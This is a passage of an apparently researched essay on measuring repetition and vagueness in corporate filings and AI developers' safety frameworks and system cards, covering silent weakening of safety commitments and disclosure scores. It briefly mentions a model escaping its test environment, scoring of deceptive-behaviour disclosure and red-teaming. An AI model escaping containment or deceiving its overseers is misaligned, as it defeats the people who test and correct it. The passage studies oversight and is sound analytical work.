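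The investment earned an abnormal return of between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to about 7% a year. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that movements in the whole market do not explain. Cohen and colleagues also allowed for other influences, such as company size. These figures weight companies by their market value, so tiny firms have little effect on them. The gains continued to accumulate for up to 18 months and did not reverse, as they probably would have if investors had overreacted. Companies that changed their text more also had lower profits and sales two quarters later, and more of them went bankrupt.

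But the researchers detected no effect on prices in the ten days before or after each filing. They argue that investors did not notice the changes and learned the news months later from the press or the next earnings figures.

Their example, picked because it fits their findings, is Baxter, an American maker of medical products. One year its annual report warned of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump. The next report, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump nearly three times as often. The share price did not react for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling its own, and the shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks. The revised warning kept all 15 words of the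 old sentence and added five, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 and a cosine of 0.87, almost the same as for the invented sentences about cyber risk, so a score for that sentence alone would not have alarmed anyone.

The SEC's download records provide better evidence of inattention. Some investors download this year's report and last year's together, presumably to compare them. When more investors did this, prices reacted more on filing and the later returns were smaller, though the difference in later returns was statistically significant for only two of the four similarity measures. About a third of filings included explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year". The later returns came mainly from the other two-thirds, so investors seem to have responded well enough to changes that were pointed out to them.

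The study's abstract gives returns of "up to 188 basis points" a month (1.88%, or over 22% a year), a figure that needs more caution than it usually gets. It is several times the main result and comes from changes to the section on risk factors, where companies list what could go wrong. It is also the highest of many estimates, covering several sections and four measures of similarity, and changes to the management discussion yielded only 0.11% to 0.22%. Cohen and colleagues call the results for individual sections "suggestive but not definitive". There is much better evidence that changes in reports predict returns at all. S&P Global's *Textual Consistency in Corporate Filings Signals Outperformance* (2021) reports an effect in the same direction using section-by-section cosine scores, although S&P sells research of this kind to investors.

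*Lazy Prices* seems to have a better argument than Brown and Tucker. A weak reaction on filing day could mean that the text is empty or that nobody is comparing it with last year's, but empty text would not predict bankruptcies. Brown and Tucker may still be right about the growing repetition. Cohen and colleagues counted over 12 times as many edits per report at the end of their period as at the start, but they counted edits across whole reports, which had grown about sixfold, while Brown and Tucker scored a single section and adjusted for its length.

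If customers and regulators do not react to a system card, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the card is a formality, because they may not have compared it with the previous one.

### Counting stock phrases

To detect boilerplate, which is text that would fit almost any company, researchers have to compare companies with each other. Comparing a company only with its own past doesn't work, because it may repeat a sentence that would fit no other company. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, compared English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011. They borrowed from plagiarism detection the idea that people who write independently rarely produce the same string of words, even on the same subject.

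The researchers identify every sequence of four consecutive words within a sentence that appears in at least 60% of the reports from a company's home country. They then drop the most common sequences, those in more than 80% of the country's reports or at least 75% of the worldwide sample. They found that these were mostly ordinary grammatical phrases, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulations require. A sentence with any of the remaining sequences counts as boilerplate, and the company's score is the percentage of its words in such sentences.

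This method is crude because four stock words are enough to count a whole sentence as boilerplate, even if it also gives a useful figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence tested a version that did not count sentences with informative numbers as boilerplate, and their conclusions did not change. A bigger problem for AI documents is that the measure needs many authors. With the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the band between 60% and 80% would contain only phrases that eight or nine of them used, so a single company's rewrite could move a phrase in or out of the band.

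Companies with more boilerplate in their reports tended to have fewer analysts following them and fewer institutional investors, and their shares were harder to trade. Boilerplate may drive readers away, or companies with few readers may not bother to write carefully. Lang and Stice-Lawrence are hesitant about cause and effect.

For trends in American reports, the fullest study is by Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*. They examined 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013, and separated three kinds of repetition:

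| Kind of text | Which words count | Median report, all years | Change, 1996 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Words in sentences that occur verbatim elsewhere in the same report | About 2,300 words | From 800 to almost 3,300 words |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | About 10,900 words | Roughly tripled |
| "Sticky" | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's own previous report | About 22,500 words | Roughly tripled |

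The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 over the same period, so repetition grew faster than the reports did. Specificity fell, as did the number of informative figures per thousand words. (*Lazy Prices* has average length growing sixfold over nearly the same years. The studies cleaned the filings differently, and Dyer and colleagues left out the short forms that small businesses used to file, which probably accounts for some of the gap.)

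This study's definition of boilerplate hardly overlaps with the earlier one. Lang and Stice-Lawrence excluded phrases that nearly every company uses, reasoning that the law often requires them, while this study counts any phrase above the 75% threshold. Some of the boilerplate in the American reports is therefore wording that companies had little choice about.

To find out where the extra text came from, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical technique that groups words into topics based on which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth in length: the valuation of assets at current prices, companies' internal controls over their accounts, and risk factors. Each had grown sharply when a new rule required companies to discuss it, and all three were unusually repetitive and unspecific. Changes in the companies themselves, such as their size,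 complexity or losses, did not explain the trends.

When the rule on risk factors took effect in 2005, the riskiest fifth of companies, judged by how much their share prices fluctuated, added relatively little because they had already been writing about risk at length voluntarily. The safest fifth added a great deal, and their additions had more boilerplate, more repetition and fewer figures than the riskiest companies' text. The rule had made these safer companies write about risk when they had little to report. Companies may therefore use boilerplate simply to fill a required section, so its presence doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding bad news.

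Not every new rule had this effect. The companies for which asset valuation mattered most expanded their discussion of it more than twice as much as those for which it mattered least, but the two groups did not differ consistently in repetition. Dyer and colleagues think companies had used their freedom to leave out what was immaterial. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that when many countries required their companies to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards in 2005, reports grew longer while boilerplate fell. Their measure may partly explain the fall, since it ignores wording that nearly every company adopts because of a rule. But the standards also required substantive information on matters such as pensions and financial instruments. On this evidence, a legal duty to publish does not always produce boilerplate. The risk seems greatest when a rule makes every company discuss a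 subject, including companies with nothing to say about it.

### Why repetition can be useful

Dyer and colleagues avoid calling the trends harmful. They did not test whether the reports had become less informative, and they note that standard wording might be preferable in some contexts because it makes unusual statements easier to spot.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence consider one kind of similarity good. They compared each report with those of up to 30 companies of similar size in the same industry and year, and treated a high cosine as a sign that readers could compare the companies. Reports that resembled those of American companies in this way were associated with more analysts, more institutional investors and easier trading, while shared four-word phrases were associated with less of all three. Using the same words as other companies evidently differs from using the same sentences. The Financial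 Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, says that in comparable information "like things must look alike and different things must look different". If AI developers ran the same test with the same settings and described it in the same terms, their cards would be more similar and more useful to readers.

Repetition from year to year can also help readers notice changes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain risk has grown since last year, and looks up the sentence about it in the new report. If developers reword such a sentence 70% of the time when the risk has grown and 10% of the time when it hasn't, rewording is seven times as likely when the risk has grown. A reworded sentence therefore raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 44%, while an unchanged one lowers it to 3.6%. If developers reworded half of these sentences for style even when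 the risk hadn't grown, a reworded sentence would raise the estimate only to 13%. The extra rewriting would make the report less informative, even though it would look less like boilerplate.

*Lazy Prices* suggests that company filings are closer to the case where changes stand out. The researchers classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone, and shares in companies that made few changes did better than shares in companies that made many. An unchanged report was, if anything, mildly good news, though the gains from buying the first group faded quickly while the losses in the second persisted.

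This defense of repetition depends on companies changing the text when something goes wrong. Readers learn nothing from a repeated sentence if the company would have repeated it whatever had happened. Cohen and colleagues suggest that American companies update their text partly because shareholders have mostly sued over undisclosed bad news. Nobody has shown that AI developers update theirs as reliably.

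Repeated text is suspicious only if the thing it describes has changed. A company that has sold the same products for 20 years can truthfully keep describing them in the same words, and an AI developer can do the same for the committee that reviews its releases. A similarity score cannot show whether the subject has changed. Even if it has, someone still has to read the passage to see whether the few words that differ are the ones that matter.

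### When companies write for machines

All of these methods assume that companies don't write with the methods in mind, an assumption that has become less safe. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Many of the programs downloading these reports feed investment decisions, and some score a report by its tone.

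*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers prepared filings that were easier for software to process and avoided language that algorithms score negatively. The study used automated downloads of a company's filings and the share of its stock held by investors equipped with AI to estimate how many of its readers were machines.

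Such companies might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked at two changes in the algorithms. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, to replace general dictionaries that classed neutral accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that can use context to classify a word's tone. The findings from both changes supported the conclusion that the drop in measured negative tone was a response to machine readers.

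A filing that software can parse easily is also easier for readers to check. But a company that avoids words because they are on a list of negative terms may still report the same bad news in milder language. A researcher who counts negative words would then wrongly conclude that the company's outlook has improved.

Measures of repetition would be at least as easy to defeat. Changing one word in every four breaks every four-word match with another company's text, and a language model can reword a whole chapter in seconds without changing its meaning. A developer worried about accusations of boilerplate could do this to each new card. A listed company may do the opposite and keep its old wording to avoid attracting traders who bet against companies that change theirs. Either habit would weaken the link between wording and facts, so repetition scores are more trustworthy for documents written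 before anyone used such scores to judge companies.

Cao and colleagues found that companies managed their tone more when they needed money from outside investors and when they faced little risk of being sued. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to limit how much a company will adjust its language to suit an algorithm.

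## What text comparison shows about AI safety documents

The most thorough comparison of successive AI safety documents so far covers safety frameworks, not system cards. Frameworks consist largely of promises, and most developers publish some account of what they changed in a new version, which a researcher can check against the two texts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) did this with the frameworks of twelve developers. Only seven had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The findings come from twelve of their revisions, which yielded 710 commitments to trace.

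### Silent changes to safety frameworks

In this study, a commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, then listed any new commitments. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another.

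Zhu also supplies a definition of "material", which California's law lacks. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the developer
- what the developer will disclose, and to whom
- what follows from a given result

Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, because such a list sets the scope of the promise. Rewording a promise with the same force, or dropping an item from a list of examples, is not material.

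For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. Two rates follow:

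strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share of changes that went unannounced is 64% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate).

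| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
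| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |

Longer accounts did not identify a noticeably larger share of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what its rivals did, but it clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 identified 14 of 27 changes in 358 words, the highest rate in the table.

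The 64% excludes the most and least open revisions. Anthropic has published redlines (marked-up copies) for five other revisions, and Zhu excluded these because a redline shows every edit, although it doesn't show which edits matter. The figure also excludes four revisions that xAI made to its framework without publishing any account of the changes. Counting all 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

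One commitment missing from version 3.0 is Anthropic's promise, in version 2.2, to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline but for which it had not yet worked out a threshold. Anthropic did not mention the removal in its account of the revision. Someone who read only version 3.0 would not know that the promise had existed.

Other losses of detail involve only a few words. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", an edit that would barely affect a similarity score but removed both the example rate and the baseline years. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, although this one had become less specific. Zhu counts the change as partially announced.

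Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers also added 173 commitments. When these are included, just under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers tended to loosen old promises while making new ones, but counting cannot show which mattered more because it treats every change equally. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework at least every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. This counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

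Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were not clearly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu connects this with decoupling, since an organization that keeps up a structure for show would say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. But on the lenient reading the gap almost vanishes, at 33% against 30%, because developers omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings but more often mentioned the subject of a weakened promise without making clear that the promise was now weaker. A company that describes a whole revision as an improvement will produce this pattern even if it hides nothing deliberately, because its description will be right about the promises it strengthened and wrong about those it weakened. The sample is also small, with only 54 strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent,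 so the gap is less certain than the usual statistical test suggests.

The strict rate was 60% for the three accounts published before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five published after. The two groups contain mostly different companies, though. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. These results show no sign that the law made accounts more complete, but there are too few revisions to detect a modest effect. A justification also need not list what changed, so Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change.

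The study's main weakness is that its author was the only human who coded the data. A Claude model coded it first. Zhu, who wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis, then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models repeated the coding several times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where they disagreed with the existing codes. This lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on which ones the developer had announced. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced.

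Nobody has measured the same rate for other company documents, such as banks' risk policies or websites' privacy policies, so 64% may be normal.

Even so, the results show that developers rewrite these documents heavily, which is evidence against the simplest form of the ritual view, in which a company writes a framework once and then forgets it. But developers don't point out most of the changes, and Cohen and colleagues' work on company filings suggests that few readers will notice them.

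### Model cards for open-weight models

Researchers have compared the wording of model cards mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae and colleagues counted keywords in their 500 Hugging Face cards, which covered the most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026, and also compared the cards' text. They used a language model to turn each card's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compressed these lists to plot each card as a point on a chart, and used the k-means algorithm to group cards that were close together.

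Several of the groups corresponded to particular developers. Cards from the many other developers were spread widely across the chart.

This shows that developers have house styles, but not that their cards are boilerplate. Boilerplate should make different companies' cards hard to tell apart, and these were fairly easy to tell apart, which suggests the opposite. That may be partly just because Meta's cards mention Llama and Google's mention Gemma. Models from the same company also often share training data, safeguards and licenses, so their cards can accurately describe these in the same words. Because all the cards date from one day, the study cannot show whether a developer repeats itself from one release to the next.

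*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It scored how much the documents for 26 open code-writing models disclosed about 20 ethical topics, such as consent for data use, workers' pay and carbon emissions. The topics did not include dangerous capabilities. For 28 pairs of releases from the same model family, the study compared how similar the two model cards' wording was with how much their disclosure scores changed. Pairs with more similar wording tended to show smaller changes in disclosure, with a correlation of -0.45 after controlling for the number of releases between the two models. The number of releases itself made little difference.

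This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that new wording reflects new facts, because both measures come from the same cards. A card that repeats its predecessor word for word will almost certainly get the same score.

Xu and colleagues also found that much of the information that seemed to disappear from system cards between releases was in other documents. When they looked only at the cards, they found 14 large falls in disclosure and 7 large rises. When they followed the cards' links to technical papers and other documents, they found 7 large falls and 16 large rises.

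Other researchers have coded content directly instead of comparing wording. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared 24 pairs of successive releases on 24 items of information about how developers had trained their models. The later release disclosed less in 11 pairs, more in six and the same amount in seven. Some changes did not show up in the totals. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family of fully open models, both met the requirements for 17 items, but OLMo 3 had gained three and lost three. For example, its documentation newly described the computing hardware but no longer gave enough detail on how much computation the final training used. A similarity score for a whole system card could also miss such losses if a developer dropped one test and described another at similar length.

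### One passage in two system cards

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how similar successive system cards are. Zhu excluded system cards because they report on a model at one moment and are not standing policies. The available evidence is the judgment of people who read the cards closely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the cards for Anthropic's three previous models as "very similar documents" and passed quickly over what had not changed much.

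The Norwegian research institute Simula compared the same Anthropic card with four earlier ones, also by reading them. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. A similarity score would probably have missed this, because removing a few sentences from a 319-page document barely changes the score. Simula also found that the card reported declines in safety, but under reassuring headlines.

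One example is the "Training data and process" section in the cards for Fable 5, from June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.1, from September 1. In June, Anthropic wrote that its web crawler "follows" industry-standard practices and that the model had undergone "substantial" further training. In September, it wrote that the crawler "adheres to" those practices and that the further training was "rigorous". Eight of the eleven sentences differ, counting changes as small as one word or a version number, but none of these differences adds information about how the company trained the model. The only new fact, in an added sentence, is that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The two versions share 122 of 143 distinct words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.85.

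The statement about alignment risk in the executive summary changed much more. In June the company called this risk "very low". In September it wrote "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Jaccard similarity of the two statements is 0.12. The stock passage stayed almost the same, while the risk statement changed when the company's assessment did, which is what readers should hope for. But two passages from one pair of cards don't establish a trend, and other chapters might show the reverse.

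The example also shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. A researcher who had saved the June card before Anthropic corrected its summary would have seen "low" in both documents and concluded that the rating had not changed.

### How to compare successive system cards

A proper study would test whether the text of system cards changes more when the underlying facts change more, as Brown and Tucker did for company filings. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair.

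#### Choosing the pairs

A system card, unlike an annual report, may have two obvious predecessors. Anthropic released Opus 5 between the two Fable cards, so the Fable 5.1 card could be paired with the Fable 5 card by model line or with a card published in between by date. Pairing by date is better for detecting copying, because whoever writes a card probably starts from the latest one. Pairing by model line is closer to what an upgrading customer needs to know. A study could report both, since any difference between the results would also be informative.

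Some cards are incomplete without earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes its approach to safety as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards. A program that compared it with the full GPT-5 card would find much of the text missing, even though OpenAI reported little change. Researchers should either insert the earlier text that such a card relies on or analyze these updates separately. They should also include risk reports and other linked documents, because Xu and colleagues' result nearly reversed when they followed the links. Companies correct cards after release, so researchers should keep a dated copy of each version.

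#### Separating template text from results

A single score for a whole card would mix passages that should stay the same with passages that should change. The first step is to replace model names, version numbers and dates with placeholders, so that updating "Fable 5" to "Fable 5.1" doesn't count as a change. Sentences that then match or nearly match those in at least two earlier cards from the same developer can be set aside as template text. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), a partial precedent, measured how closely the headings and word counts of Hugging Face cards matched those of a proposed documentation template.

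The remaining text either describes how the developer ran its tests or judges what the results mean, and the researcher should score the two separately. Stable descriptions of method let readers compare one model's results with the previous model's. Judgments that stay the same while the results change are the most likely sign that reporting has become a formality. The results themselves are mostly numbers in tables, which the researcher should record as data instead of counting as words.

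#### Allowing for new tests

Developers change their tests so often that some of the new text in any card merely describes new tests. The cyberattack chapters in the two Fable cards both report results from ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The June chapter also includes CyberGym, which the September chapter replaces with ExploitGym. Elsewhere, a test can change but keep its name, as Terminal-Bench did between versions 2.1 and 4.0.

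The comparison of wording should cover only tests that appear in both cards in the same version and with the same settings. New and discontinued tests belong in a separate list, with the last score on each discontinued test. A developer may drop a test because every model now passes it or because its newest model did badly, and the last score would help readers tell which.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that six of nine companies that sell access to their models publish safety comparisons between versions. When a company runs the old and new models on the same test, the difference in scores directly measures how much the facts have changed. Scores from outside evaluators would be better, because the people who wrote the card would not have chosen them.

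The facts can also change without a new card. A company can alter a model's safeguards or instructions after release, or replace the model behind a name that customers keep using, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that it was serving the model its safety documents described. Measurements of the facts should therefore date from as close to the card's release as possible.

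#### Allowing for the gap between releases

Annual reports come a year apart, but only 84 days separate the two Fable cards. Some passages would be the same after twelve weeks simply because little had happened. Dividing the amount of new text by the number of days would not solve this, since a model can improve greatly in a short time or hardly at all in a long one. It is better to estimate the influences together:

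change in wording = *a* + *b* × change in results + *c* × days between cards + *d* × difference in length

Here *b* is the average change in wording when the results change by one unit and the other two quantities stay the same. The informative view predicts that *b* is well above zero in the judgments about danger and close to zero in the template text. If *b* is close to zero in both, the company revises its judgments no more when results change than when they don't, as the ritual view predicts.

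The study also needs a baseline for how much wording changes when nothing has happened. Xu and colleagues obtained one by comparing models of different sizes from the same release. They found large differences in disclosure in 1.4% of those comparisons, against 6.9% of comparisons between successive releases. For system cards, the baseline could come from comparing corrected versions of a single card, because they all describe the same model.

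The leading developers have published dozens of system cards, while Cohen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of filings. Comparing chapters instead of whole cards would give more data, but chapters from the same card are not independent, so the analysis would have to treat them as a group. Any estimate of *b* would be rough for some years.

#### Dealing with paraphrase

The formula is only as reliable as its measure of wording, and word counts cannot distinguish a thorough revision from a language model's paraphrase. Such a paraphrase is plausible and need not be meant to deceive, since staff may use AI to draft the card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model produced 48 model cards, and their median similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.9.

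Embeddings can detect much of this paraphrasing because they compare texts by meaning. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) used them on system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5 had a similarity in meaning of 0.868 but essentially no text in common. A similar result for two safety reports from one developer would suggest paraphrase.

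Embeddings have the opposite weakness. Two passages about the same risk in the same kind of model will usually get a high similarity score, and changing one passage's risk rating from "low" to "very low" may barely change that score. A score of 0.9 therefore means little until the researcher knows what two unrelated cards would score.

Passages about danger probably have to be compared claim by claim, as Zhu did with commitments. A coder would list each card's claims about risk, match each to its counterpart in the next card, and record whether the developer kept, changed or dropped it. Language models can do the first pass, but at least two people who did not write the coding rules should independently code a sample, without knowing how the test results had changed. Similarity scores would still help coders decide which passages to read first.

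## Are the claims specific enough to check?

Comparing a developer's successive documents can show that a claim has changed, but not whether anyone could have tested it. "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" can be new this year and still be too vague for any result to contradict. Accounting researchers measure vagueness in company reports by counting specific details and, more recently, by having language models grade each passage. Several groups now score AI developers' documents too, and in a few cases an outside evaluator has been able to compare a public claim with the evidence behind it.

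### Counting particulars and grading passages

A widely used measure comes from Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. They ran the risk-factor sections of American annual reports through a program that recognizes the names of people, places and organizations, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Then they calculated

specificity = number of particulars / number of words in the section

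Analysts were better at assessing a company's risk when its section scored higher, so the measure does capture something useful. But it counts particulars regardless of what they are about. "Acme Labs opened its San Francisco testing office in May 2026" has three particulars in 11 words and scores 0.27, while "The model escaped from its test environment twice" scores zero. System cards are full of names, dates and percentages, so they would probably score well even if all their statements about danger were vague.

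Grading passages by their meaning avoids part of this problem. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) applied this method to 9,821 annual reports published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 companies listed in Britain. A keyword search found the passages about AI. A language model then picked out those that described AI as a risk and graded each as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact ...", could appear unchanged in any report. A moderate passage identifies an area of risk, such as new AI rules that may affect the company's legal obligations, but does not explain how the harm would come about or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains both, as when a company reports setting aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a stated date.

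The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Of the 643 reports that mentioned it in 2025, about 11% were graded boilerplate, 78.5% moderate and 10.4% substantive, the top grade. Those substantive reports made up 4.3% of all reports that year. Most of the 643 named a real area of risk but went no further. The substantive share had been close to a tenth since 2023, so the text did not become emptier as more companies wrote about AI.

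The 4.3% figure also depends on the scoring rule, which gave each report the most common grade among its passages. A report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counted as moderate, so more than 4.3% of reports may contain at least one substantive passage. Jaworski and Sutton describe the grades as approximate because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. When they compared the model's labels with one person's labels for 474 passages, agreement was 0.73 (out of 1) on the type of mention but only 0.33 on the kind of risk.

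American reports show almost the same growth. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and called boilerplate common, but did not measure how much there was. The British grades suggest that some text that readers dismiss as boilerplate would count as moderate on a three-point scale.

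Most companies in both studies use AI rather than build leading models, so the figures are not findings about system cards. The American sample did include Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. When these and other large technology companies discussed harm to society, they tended to attribute it to misuse by other people. None of the 444 sentences concerned dangerous capabilities, the main subject of safety frameworks. Annual reports must cover risks to the company and its investors, so a developer can comply without discussing the risk its models pose to everyone else.

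### Scoring AI developers' documents

The best-known scores for AI developers measure whether a company discloses something, and only partly how well. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about each company's main model, including how the company built it and how people use it. The average was 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

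The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much companies cut back. The team changed the questions for the first time and made several harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% to 30%, and companies that do so score considerably higher. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, which had one of the best scores, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

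Only 11 of the 100 questions deal with the model's risks, the safeguards trained into it, its protection against theft or its danger thresholds. On these subjects, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report test results but say little about their methods, rarely enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

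*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave more weight to safety, with safety tests and critical risks together making up 45% of the score. For less than $3 in total, a program searched the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". Deceptive behavior was worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points, more than on any other topic.

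xAI had one of the highest scores in the Atlas, about 80%, in the same month that it tied for last place in the Transparency Index. Both results can be right, because many of the Index's questions cover training data, computing power and usage, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, misuse and resistance to attack, which earn points in the Atlas. But anyone who uses a transparency score to measure informativeness has to decide which questions matter, and the designers' choices are sometimes odd. The Atlas, for example, awards two points for a model's token count (roughly, how much text it can handle) and one for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

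A completed field can also be uninformative, since an entry is evidence about risk only if its content depends on the model. The Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose their risk thresholds. One developer might promise to act if a model "substantially increases" the risk of an attack, and another might promise to act if a model reaches a given score on a named test. A lenient scorer would credit both, although nobody could show that the first developer had broken its promise.

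The STREAM standard is an attempt to specify that content for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts. It is a checklist that developers can follow and outsiders can use to grade a report. Among other things it asks for

- a sample question with the model's answer
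- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- a comparison with human performance, or a reason for not having one
- the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion, and whether it wrote these down beforehand
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

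STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could describe a bad test perfectly. Unlike a yes-or-no score, a perfect description would let readers see that the test was bad.

Such details are often missing from test results of all kinds. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the scores lack at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside group both reported a result, the outside group's report included the settings 16.6% of the time, and the developer's never did. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, all results came from a single party. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Some of the missing settings may be in documents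 the database does not draw on, but the disagreement between organizations suggests that the settings matter.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model "scored 38% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below our threshold of 45%". This is far more specific than most safety claims, but a reader still can't tell from it whether the model is safe, and each missing fact could reverse the conclusion.

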